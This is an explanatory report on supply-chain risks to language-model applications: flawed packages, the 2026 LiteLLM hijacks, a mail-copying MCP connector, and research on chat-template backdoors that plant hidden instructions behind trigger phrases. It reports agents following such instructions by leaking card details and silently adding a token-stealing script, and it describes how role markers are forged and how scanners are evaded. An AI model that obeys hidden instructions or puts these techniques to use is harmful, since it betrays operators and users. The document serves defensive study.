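A clean draft model can help expose a tampered main model. When a trigger makes the main model write something unusual, the draft model keeps proposing ordinary text, and the acceptance rate changes. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses this change as a warning sign, which takes almost no extra computation. The signal was weaker when the drafting part was built into the main model, as in Gemma-4-31B. The method also requires a clean draft model, so a developer who takes both models from the same untrusted publisher can't rely on it.

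## 2025 and 2026: vulnerable and hijacked software packages

Apart from its models, a language-model application is ordinary software. Developers install most of it as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. These packages can contain accidental flaws, which four large studies have counted. An attacker can also take over a package and publish a harmful version under its trusted name. The best-documented takeovers are those of LiteLLM, which attackers hijacked twice in 2026.

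### Four counts of known flaws

The four studies had different starting points. Wang and colleagues started with popular tools for building and running language-model applications, and collected flaws in them that became public between January 2023 and October 2024. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) started with finished applications on Hugging Face and traced the packages each one needed. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code of 52 language models and the packages it uses. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) started with security advisories on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and collected those dated from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models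 or related tools.

| Study | Date | Sample | Known flaws | Length of dependency chains | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | February 2025 | 75 tools | 529 | Not measured | 300 flaws had one, but 24 of the fixes did not work |
| Ma and colleagues | July 2025 | 3,859 applications and 8,862 libraries | 1,229 in libraries | Most often 7, at most 15 | 1,152 flaws had one |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2025 | 52 models and 482 packages | 890 | Not measured | Median of 25 days when the fix came after disclosure |
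| Shifat and colleagues | April 2026 | 133 packages | 295 advisories | Not measured | About four in five had one |

The totals are not comparable because the researchers counted different things. Only Liu and colleagues measured how long fixes took, and only Ma and colleagues measured how deep the dependencies went.

### Where the flaws were

Of the flaws that Wang and colleagues collected, half (266) were in the application layer, including 210 in the chat windows and web pages that people use. Another 226 were in the model layer, mainly in tools for monitoring and training models, and 37 were in the data layer. The researchers found few flaws in quantization tools (seven), llama.cpp (five) or Ollama (eight).

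These low numbers partly reflect where people had looked for flaws, so they don't show that the engines are safe. Of the 597 reports examined by hand, 397 came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software.

A few packages can also account for most of the flaws in a study. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 632 of the 890 flaws (71%) were in TensorFlow, the website framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible, so an application that uses none of the three avoids those flaws. Among the libraries that Ma and colleagues traced, the image library Pillow had the most critical flaws, with 36, followed by LangChain with 24.

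Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming weakness in the advisories they studied. The most common weaknesses were failures to stop outside input from running as code or as a command, and unsafe methods of rebuilding objects from data. When they labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by type of risk, 44 involved the supply chain, more than any other type.

Software has long had flaws because it trusted unsafe input, and language models add a new source of such input. In 28 of the flaws that Wang and colleagues studied, the software trusted a model's output. LlamaIndex, a library for searching documents, could run Python code that a model wrote in answer to a question, so an attacker could phrase a question to make the model write harmful code. The developers then blocked code that contained certain patterns, such as names with underscores, but a later attack worked without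 them. The study found 24 ineffective fixes, which led to 34 further flaws.

### Long chains and late updates

Ma and colleagues found that dependency chains were most often seven packages deep, and that 49% of the applications relied on at least one library with a known flaw. For example, the printer company might choose a package for searching its manuals that needs a networking package, which in turn needs a package for reading web addresses. If that last package has a flaw, the company may have to wait even after a fix appears, because the networking package may accept only the old version until its maintainers change it.

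About 70% of the affected applications could reduce their risk by installing versions that already existed. However, many of the applications were small demonstrations, and 2,498 had 50 likes or fewer, so the 49% may not apply to software that a company maintains for paying customers. The researchers' total of 1,555 problems also does not match the sum of its parts, which is 1,622, but the number of library flaws is the same throughout.

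Flaws often exist for years before they are disclosed. Liu and colleagues found a median time to disclosure of 56.2 months in their sample, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Developers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, and had not fixed the other 3.1%. For critical flaws fixed after disclosure, the median time to a fix was 15 days.

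Model developers who installed a fix took a median of 11 days after the fixed version appeared, and in one case 502 days. That median covers only a minority of developers, because only nine of the 52 repositories contained any accepted change that dealt with a flaw. Of 33 repositories that listed required package versions, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

Such delays may matter more now that AI agents can study a published fix and work out how to attack anyone who has not installed it. LiteLLM gave this reason in autumn 2026 when it announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them.

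### What the counts leave out

A package can contain a flaw in code that the application never runs, so Liu and colleagues describe their results as potential exposure. The printer company, for example, might use a document library only to read plain text, while the flaw is in the part that reads images. To find out whether the assistant runs the flawed code, someone would have to trace which functions it calls or watch it run. The other three studies don't show whether applications run the flawed code either.

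Whether a flaw exposes an application can also depend on the application's settings. In 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed a critical flaw that let outsiders bypass its login. According to LiteLLM, the flaw affected only installations that had turned on a login method that is off by default. A count of vulnerable dependencies would still include one critical flaw for every application with an unpatched version, even if that method was off.

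The counts can also be too low, because they include only reported flaws. The long delays before disclosure suggest that today's packages contain many unreported ones. The counts are also no help in spotting a new hijack, because databases don't list a harmful release until someone discovers it.

### Flaws in inference engines

An inference engine often accepts requests over a network, so a mistake in it can expose the whole server. Wang and colleagues describe two flaws in TorchServe, a program that loads models and answers requests. In one, the interface for adding models accepted a model archive from any web address by default, so an outsider who could reach the interface could make the server fetch and run a harmful model.

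The second flaw was in how TorchServe unpacked archives. If the name of a file in an archive pointed outside the intended folder, TorchServe would still write the file there, so an attacker could place files anywhere on the server where TorchServe had permission to write. Both attacks used files packaged with the weights rather than the weights themselves, so testing the model's answers would not have revealed them.

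Language-model engines have similar problems. One advisory that Shifat and colleagues cite concerns vLLM, which unsafely rebuilt objects from untrusted data, the same type of weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. Besides updating the engine, developers can keep its management interface off the public internet so that fewer people can reach any undiscovered flaws.

### Connected tools

Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. A small program called a connector, or MCP server, receives the model's request and passes it to an email service, a database or another system. The connector needs access to that system, so a faulty or malicious connector can do a lot of damage.

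In April 2026, the security company OX Security warned about Anthropic's software kit for MCP. When an application starts a connector on its own machine, the kit runs whatever command the application gives it, so outsiders who can influence the command can run their own programs. LiteLLM was affected, but only users with a valid key could reach the vulnerable part, which its developers then limited to administrators.

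A connector can also be malicious by design. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial npm package for sending email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. The first 15 versions worked normally, and its maker added the copying in the 16th. A developer who had checked an early version and then accepted updates automatically would have installed the malicious one. The model worked normally and the emails still reached the right people, so users had little reason to suspect the connector.

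### March 2026: a security scanner leads to LiteLLM

Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a shared server that forwards their staff's requests to model services and tracks costs. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), the gateway stores the keys to all of a company's model accounts in one database. An attacker who breaks into the server can therefore take every key.

The first hijack began with Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers gained control of Trivy's add-on for GitHub and, on 19 March, changed its version labels to point to a malicious release. Projects that used those labels then ran software that stole their passwords and keys.

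LiteLLM used the Trivy scanner when it built its packages, and its *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the likely origin of the attack. The attackers obtained a token that let them upload packages to PyPI in LiteLLM's name. They did not need to change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), both were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from infected computers.

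HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 also added a configuration file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran with any Python program on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

A mistake in the second version exposed the attack. The malware started a new copy of Python, which read the same configuration file and started another copy, and so on. According to Snyk, a developer named McMahon noticed when his computer ran out of memory and froze. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

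The attackers tried to disrupt the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the project owner's account closed the public report on GitHub, while hundreds of bots spammed the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's account as well.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with the software it needs, was not affected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the hijack had exposed 2,500 organisations. It reached that figure by reconstructing who could have been affected, not by counting confirmed victims.

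Attackers hijacked other AI packages. In May, Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including mistralai, which programs use to call models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected that time because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the package.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's own account of the second hijack is unusually detailed. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a mistake almost five months earlier:

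1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the keys in it, but they never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and copied a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker control of all the company's code repositories.
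3. The attacker added automated jobs to some of the repositories. These jobs copied more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who helped to maintain the project.
4. The attacker tried to make the release process take its code from a malicious repository. When the change did not get the necessary approval, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's official process then built and published version 1.107.0.

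The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped offering it at 13:23. The harmful Docker images stayed online until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM contained two pieces of malware, one that stole credentials and one that gave the attacker continuing access to the machine (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). Both ran whenever Python started. If an employee of the printer company had installed that version just to try it, an unrelated Python script for sorting invoices could have set off the malware.

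According to Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the first piece of malware collected cloud keys, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the model-provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It sent them, encrypted, to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not the number of victims. The attacker used some of the stolen keys. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could run. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

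Martin also reports that investigators linked the March hijack to a group called TeamPCP and that Australian police charged two men they believe are members. The October attacker had not been identified.

PyTorchKR advised users to delete the malicious files before installing an earlier version. The order mattered because pip, the usual installer, is a Python program, so starting it would also start the malware. Users then had to replace every password and key that the machine could reach, because any that had already been stolen would still work after the malware was deleted.

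### Why the official process published the malware

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. According to LiteLLM, the new process ran in isolated environments, gave each package less access and exposed fewer secrets. These changes made it harder for a compromised tool such as Trivy to steal a publishing token. In October, the attacker did not need to steal one because the official release process did the publishing.

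LiteLLM's build process had to take code from the right repository, get a second person's approval, and sign the result. The attacker changed which repository it used and had stolen enough accounts to act as both people. The process then signed the package automatically. The signature was genuine and correctly showed that LiteLLM's process had built the file, but it didn't show whether the code was safe.

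LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes more quickly. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the stricter rule anyway with the owner's token. But that would have left a more obvious trace, and the attacker seems to have used separate accounts to avoid attention.

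In November, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key and began to use keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the process that made it. This leaves no stored key to steal, but keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker used the real process and would have received a valid signature.

### What would have limited the damage

Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route at the start and taken little work. The company had 136 days to do so before the attacker got in. Removing the file was not enough, because anyone who had already copied the key could still use it.

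A more limited token would have helped even if the attacker had entered the agent platform. The platform only needed to suggest code changes, but its token carried all the powers of the organisation's owner. If the token had only allowed suggestions, someone else would have had to accept the attacker's changes. The attacker's attempt to change the release process failed until they used the owner's powers, which suggests that this barrier could work.

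LiteLLM could also have placed the final approval outside GitHub, where the owner's token would not have worked. The physical device gave some of this protection, but GitHub's settings controlled whether the process required it. An alert when someone turned off the restrictions on the release repository might have warned staff before the package appeared. A person on call with access to the Docker registry could have shortened the last hour of exposure.

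Users who did not install new versions automatically had some protection. In October, users were at risk if they installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version, or used a Docker tag such as "latest", while the malicious release was online. The release did not reach the private registry for LiteLLM's business customers.

Waiting one day before installing any new release would have avoided both hijacks. This also delays urgent security fixes, but a day is short compared with the median of 11 days that Liu and colleagues found. Waiting can also protect against ordinary bugs, though one day is not always enough. In July 2026, a LiteLLM update stopped some requests from reusing earlier work, and the fix took six days to arrive. LiteLLM reports that affected teams' daily costs doubled or tripled, while the answers stayed correct.

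Companies can also reduce what an attacker gains from malware, although this doesn't stop it from running. The printer company's assistant runs its model on the laptop, so it doesn't need a key to a paid model service. If the company does use such a service, it can give the assistant a separate key with a low spending limit and keep cloud passwords off the same machine.

Waiting a day works only if someone else finds the problem in that time. In March, a developer found the malware quickly because a bug in it froze his computer. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

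## 2026: chat templates with hidden instructions

The chat template in a GGUF file can change a model's answers while the weights stay the same. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that anyone who repackages a model can use the template to plant a backdoor. They published their first results in February and later added tests on agents.

### What a template does at every call

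An application keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. System messages hold the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the application), user messages hold the questions, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. Each time the application requests a reply, the chat template turns the whole list into one text, using the role markers that the model learned in training. A model given the wrong markers may answer badly or not at all.

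Ordinary chat templates often contain conditions, so a condition is not suspicious in itself. For example, a template may describe tools only when the application provides them.

The template also controls what goes into the system message, which chat models are trained to give more authority than anything a user types.

### Why a repackager can change it

The template is plain text, so a volunteer who repackages a model as a GGUF file can replace it using ordinary editing tools and upload the result. A tensor-by-tensor comparison with a clean build, like the one Patodiya did with Ollama's library, would show no difference.

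Repackaging is very common. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and about 89.5% of the quantized models on the hub used the format. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in these files. With so many templates in circulation, a developer has little reason to find an unfamiliar one suspicious.

A tampered template is easier to hide in some models than in others. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) first demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which needs a special template to call tools. Users of models without this requirement often rely on a template built into the engine, so a tampered one in the model file may never run.

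### The rule behind the attack

The altered template adds a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original. The change takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can be hundreds of lines long.

The attacker picks a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as "please answer precisely", and doesn't need to do anything after that. One file can contain several phrases, each with its own instruction.

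A filter on user input doesn't help, because the template adds its text afterwards, inside the inference engine. In the printer company's assistant, such a filter would receive an ordinary question about a paper jam that ends with "please answer precisely", and would rightly let it through. A filter on the finished reply does check the result, but one that looks for unsafe content would let through a polite answer with the wrong part number.

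*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes a different version of the attack, which puts the hidden instruction into every conversation and relies on the model to notice the trigger. On a test with 14 categories, a trigger word made Llama 3.1 70B put 93.9% of texts into the attacker's category, compared with 7.1% normally. On a test of product reviews, the share rose only from 16.7% to 35.6%. The instruction worked better in the system message than in the user's message on all five tests. This version is easier to discover because the instruction is visible in the finished text of every conversation.

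### Wrong answers and planted links

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The altered template contained a hidden instruction to make subtle errors in a confident tone. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. Using the phrase with the original template, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

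| Model | Accuracy, original template (%) | Accuracy, altered template with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 4.4 |

The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model gave the correct answer, the priesthood, with the original template but gave medicine with the altered one.

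In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a web link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models did so in about 90% of replies when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in text that a web page doesn't display, and 67% when it was encoded. None included it without the trigger. Even with the trigger, Llama-3.2-1B included the visible link only 39% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B never produced the encoded one.

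Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way. The Llama results fit this view, but Qwen3-4B resisted far better than the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not show a causal link.

### Whether the inference engine matters

The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Triggered accuracy stayed between 2.0% and 9.8% in every combination, and the planted link appeared in 54.5% to 100% of replies. They conclude that the choice of engine gives no protection.

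That conclusion is too strong when a user starts a Hugging Face model directly from Ollama, which is a common way of running these files. According to Hugging Face's instructions, the hub by default picks a template from a list of common ones, using the template in the file as a guide, so a tampered template might never run. But the uploader can override that choice by adding a separate template file or system prompt to the repository, so a developer who uses this route has more than one place to check.

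### Agents that act on the hidden instruction

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues used an altered build of Qwen3-14B to run Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. The wording of the payment form triggered the hidden instruction, so the attacker did not have to supply the trigger. In all four runs that reached the payment page, the agent sent the fictional customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In three other runs, the agent never reached the payment page and sent nothing.

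They also altered a model for OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When they asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also added a link to an outside script, without mentioning the link. When someone opened the finished application, the script copied login tokens from their browser.

A broader test used two standard sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and covered 3,868 episodes. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

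| Model | AgentDojo, triggered (%) | Agent Security Bench, original template (%) | Agent Security Bench, triggered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9 | 1.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 | 17.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 6.2 | 15.8 |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's low rate is not good evidence of resistance. In about 46% of its failures on AgentDojo, its reasoning passed over the hidden instruction, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens before acting. The other two models' hidden instructions were also easier to follow because they included a ready-to-use tool request.

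The attack sometimes reduced performance enough for some users to notice. With the altered template, Mistral-8B completed 31.7% of its users' AgentDojo tasks when the trigger was absent but only 15.7% when it was present.

Most of the benchmarks' own defences made little difference, because they try to stop the agent from obeying text in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, while the hidden instruction arrives in the system message, which the agent is supposed to obey. One defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

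### Scanners and a search of the hub

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag several altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded and then removed. The scanners look for malware and unsafe loading code, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt contains neither. Wang and colleagues got the same result with their own version.

There is no public evidence that criminals have used the attack. Hodgkinson (*Trust at Inference Time*) collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, reduced them to roughly 50 templates worth reading, and found none malicious. This makes widespread tampering unlikely, but it can't rule out a few cases. In the same month, Fogel (*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, 2026) put the number of distinct templates at about 2,600, so Hodgkinson's survey must have grouped many together or missed them. Fogel, whose employer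 Pillar Security sells template scanning, also treats the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question.

### Is this a flaw in anything?

According to Fogel's 2025 report, the two companies that Pillar Security contacted did not accept the attack as a vulnerability in their products. Hugging Face received the details on 6 June 2025 and replied a week later that the issue was how its website displays templates. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, answered on 20 June that users are responsible for downloading models they trust.

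This position has some merit. The template engine works as intended, and the model follows a system instruction, as it was trained to do. Anyone who distributes a model could also tamper with its weights. No software update would remove the problem, and the sandbox that fixed CVE-2024-34359 has no effect on it.

But this only shows that the fault is in the file, not the engine. The model is following a stranger's instructions, which neither the operator nor the user has seen. By the same reasoning, one could excuse a model built to become harmful when quantized.

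For a repository with several GGUF files, Hugging Face's website displayed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a tampered one in the popular Q4_K_M build. A visitor who checked the template on the website before downloading that build would see only the clean one.

### Comparing a template with the original

The most useful defence is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one that the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files and shows any lines that differ. The comparison doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it would reveal a disguised instruction as well as an obvious one. Developers who use llama.cpp can also load the original template from a separate file instead of using the one in the downloaded file.

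Templates can differ without anyone having tampered with them. Companies add their own instructions, and Hodgkinson found many harmless mismatches, often because someone had adapted a model to different software. In 2026, a user reported in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* that a Gemma 4 file contained the full template while Hugging Face served Ollama a much shorter one. Nobody had attacked the model, but the user blamed the short template for the model's odd behaviour. Someone therefore has to read each difference and decide whether there is a good reason for it.

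The comparison needs a trustworthy original, so it can't help if the developer's own template is malicious or an attacker has taken over the developer's account. It must cover both the exact file the application loads and the template the engine actually uses, which can differ, as the Gemma 4 case shows. It also doesn't check the model's weights.

Automatic scanning doesn't require an original template for comparison. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that check the user's message for a specific phrase and then add text to the system message. To evade this scan, an attacker can disguise the phrase or spread the check over several parts of the template. A scanner that looked only for this pattern would also miss Wang and colleagues' version, which has no such check. According to a conference listing from OWASP (2026), Fogel and his colleague Omer Hofman presented a new open-source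 scanner in November that adds a classifier trained on templates from the hub. The listing doesn't include error rates.

Asking a language model to read the template has worked poorly so far. Wang and colleagues showed 40 altered templates to GPT-4o, five times each, and it never flagged 35 of them. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

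Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since the model receives the same text as it would without the backdoor unless a tester uses the phrase. If an operator records the finished text that the model receives, the record will include the hidden instruction, but only for conversations that trigger the backdoor.

### Safety instructions in the same position

An operator can also use the template's position for protection. Users can sometimes make part of a message look like a system instruction by typing the markers that separate roles. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examined 256 popular models and found that 99.6% accepted a typed marker as a real one when the software applied the template in the usual way. An option meant to prevent this is available for all 256, but 56.6% of the models remained open to forgery with it turned on.

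Fogel and colleagues wrote safety templates that remove such markers from the user's text and label the rest as untrusted. They tested one model from each family on 100 jailbreak prompts. The average refusal rate was 61% with no added protection, 69% with the safety template, and 73% with both the template and a safety-focused system prompt. Llama 3.1, however, refused more prompts with the system prompt alone (73%) than with both measures (63%).

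The models refused almost none of 100 harmless questions, but these were plain factual questions, so the test would not have shown whether the template makes a model refuse customers' oddly worded requests, a problem Kaya found with one 4-bit build. A safety template will also fail a comparison with the original developer's version, so an operator who adopts one needs to keep an approved copy and check later files against it.

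## Late 2026: the checks available at each stage

Comparing a chat template with an approved copy protects only one part of one file. Developers have checks for the other components, each for a different kind of failure. The table lists the main checks in the order a developer would need them.

| Stage | Main check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing packages | Install exact, approved files; scan for known flaws | Unplanned updates, swapped files, published flaws | Harmful releases and flaws that nobody has reported |
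| Downloading a model | Scan for malware; verify the signature; compare the template | Known code attacks, files changed after signing, altered templates | Harmful weights, including signed ones |
| Adding adapters and helper models | Test the exact combination that staff will use | Large losses of refusals or accuracy | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |
| Compressing | Give the original and the compressed build the same safety prompts | Changes of about 5 points, with 400 to 500 prompts | Smaller changes, and behaviour that the prompts don't test |
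| Packaging | List every component; keep a signed record of the build | Products that contain a flawed part, files from the wrong build process | Whether the listed parts are safe |
| Updating | Wait a day, repeat the tests, keep the old version | Hijacks that someone discovers quickly, changes in behaviour | Malware that stays hidden for longer |

### Packages: exact versions, hashes and scans

If a developer doesn't name a version, an installer normally fetches the newest one, as happened with the hijacked LiteLLM release in October. Developers can avoid this through version pinning, which means naming an exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. They usually record these versions in a lock file, which the installer follows on every machine.

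Someone can reassign an existing version number to different code, as happened with Trivy in March 2026. A lock file can therefore also list each file's hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different result. The installer calculates the hash of the downloaded file and rejects the file if its hash doesn't match the one in the lock file.

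The same precaution works for models. One of the Ollama files Patodiya sampled had new contents under the same name by the time she retested it. A developer who had recorded the original file's hash would have noticed the change.

Pinning doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious, and it keeps old flaws in place. Developers therefore combine it with dependency scanning, which compares the lock file with public databases of known flaws. A scan can't catch a hijack that nobody has reported. The scanner is also third-party software that can be compromised, as Trivy was, so it is safer to run it on a machine that holds no publishing keys.

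### Downloaded models: what a signature proves

Malware scanners look for harmful code in a model file but don't show who released it, so a separate check, model signing, identifies the publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a model-signing project and has helped write a common specification. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, a tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, which the publisher then signs. The publisher can use a stored key, a certificate or keyless signing. Before loading the model, the user's tool calculates the hashes again and checks them against the signed manifest.

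Suppose a volunteer quantizes a model for the printer company's assistant. The new file's hash begins with 4f1c, and the volunteer signs a manifest containing that hash. If an attacker later replaces the file on the hub with one whose hash begins with 92ab, the company's check fails because the hashes don't match.

Now suppose that the original model was built to become harmful when quantized, and the volunteer didn't know. The harmful file's hash begins with 4f1c, the manifest lists 4f1c, and the check passes. The signature is correct in both cases, but it proves only that the volunteer released the file, not that the file is safe.

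The original maker's signature can't verify the quantized file, because quantization changes the hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation of a model needs a new measurement and signature. Liu and Tsai add that a dishonest volunteer can produce a valid signature for a backdoored file.

A signature also protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign the weights but not the templates and settings. A signature over a whole GGUF file covers the template inside it, but not a separate template file in the same repository unless the manifest lists that file too.

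### Adapters and helper models

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend scanning adapters, accepting only signed updates and repeating safety tests. Some attackers have designed adapters that evade weight scanners, so the safety tests matter most. The developer runs the same prompts on the base model with and without the adapter. A set of 100 prompts would be enough to reveal a loss of refusals as large as the one LoRATK caused.

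The test should use the combination of models and adapters that staff will run, because two components can behave differently together than they do separately. Five optional adapters can form 31 combinations, so a company can avoid a lot of testing by allowing only the few combinations it needs.

Helper models need their own tests. The printer company could write 200 questions, note which manual passage answers each one, and count how often the search model finds it. It could test the safety filter on a set of known prompt injections and a set of ordinary questions. Repeating these tests after each change would reveal a weak model or a broad failure.

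None of these tests reliably finds a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Lelle's poisoned filter caught as many ordinary injections as the clean one. The company can limit the damage from a missed backdoor by restricting the connected tools, for example by letting the assistant look up an order but not change it.

### Compressed builds: a minimum test

A quick first step is to compare the compressed model's perplexity with that of the full-precision model. Patodiya measured five of the seven failed Ollama files and found perplexities 27 to 5,700 times those of the full-precision models. The 4-bit files of the same two models were within about 5% of full precision. This check can find a build that no longer works, but it doesn't test refusals.

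The minimum safety check is to run the same harmful and harmless prompts on the original model, an 8-bit build and the build users will receive, using the application's own set-up. If the shipped build's verdicts differ from the original's about as often as the 8-bit build's do, and the differences do not clearly lean towards answering harmful requests, they are probably ordinary variation.

The template and scoring method can affect the result more than compression does. Patodiya tested two community builds of a coding model that came without a chat template. The builds solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks with a generic template, but 98 and 101 with the right one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's measured accuracy on maths questions from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for finding the final answer in the same replies.

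### How many prompts a 5-point change needs

The number of prompts depends mainly on how often the two versions get different verdicts. If d is the share of prompts whose verdict changes and m is the size of the change that matters, the approximate number needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m² ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size m in one chosen direction. Singh uses this formula to plan tests that show two models differ by less than m.

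In Kaya's free-start test, about 17% of verdicts changed between Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build. At that rate, detecting a 5-point change takes about 420 prompts (6.18 × 0.17 ÷ 0.05²).

| Prompts whose verdict changes (%) | Prompts needed for a 5-point change | Prompts needed for a 2-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 248 | 1,546 |
| 12 | 297 | 1,855 |
| 17 | 421 | 2,628 |
| 20 | 495 | 3,092 |

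A reasonable minimum is 400 to 500 harmful prompts. Testing for changes in both directions means replacing 1.645 with 1.96, which raises the required number from 421 to about 534. The developer also needs a similar number of harmless prompts. Hundreds of slight rewordings of one request would provide much less evidence than the same number of different requests.

Using the same prompts on both versions saves a lot of work. If the original refuses 80% of harmful requests and the developer tests each version on a different set of prompts, each set needs about 790 prompts, because differences between the prompts also affect the comparison.

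The developer can test whether significantly more than half of the changes in verdict were for the worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes this test in detail.

Failing to find a loss doesn't prove there is none. Suppose a test of 420 prompts shows a net loss of 3 points, with 17% of verdicts changing. The uncertainty is about 3.3 points each way, so the true result could be anything from a slight gain to a loss of 6.3 points. The developer would need more prompts to rule out a 5-point loss.

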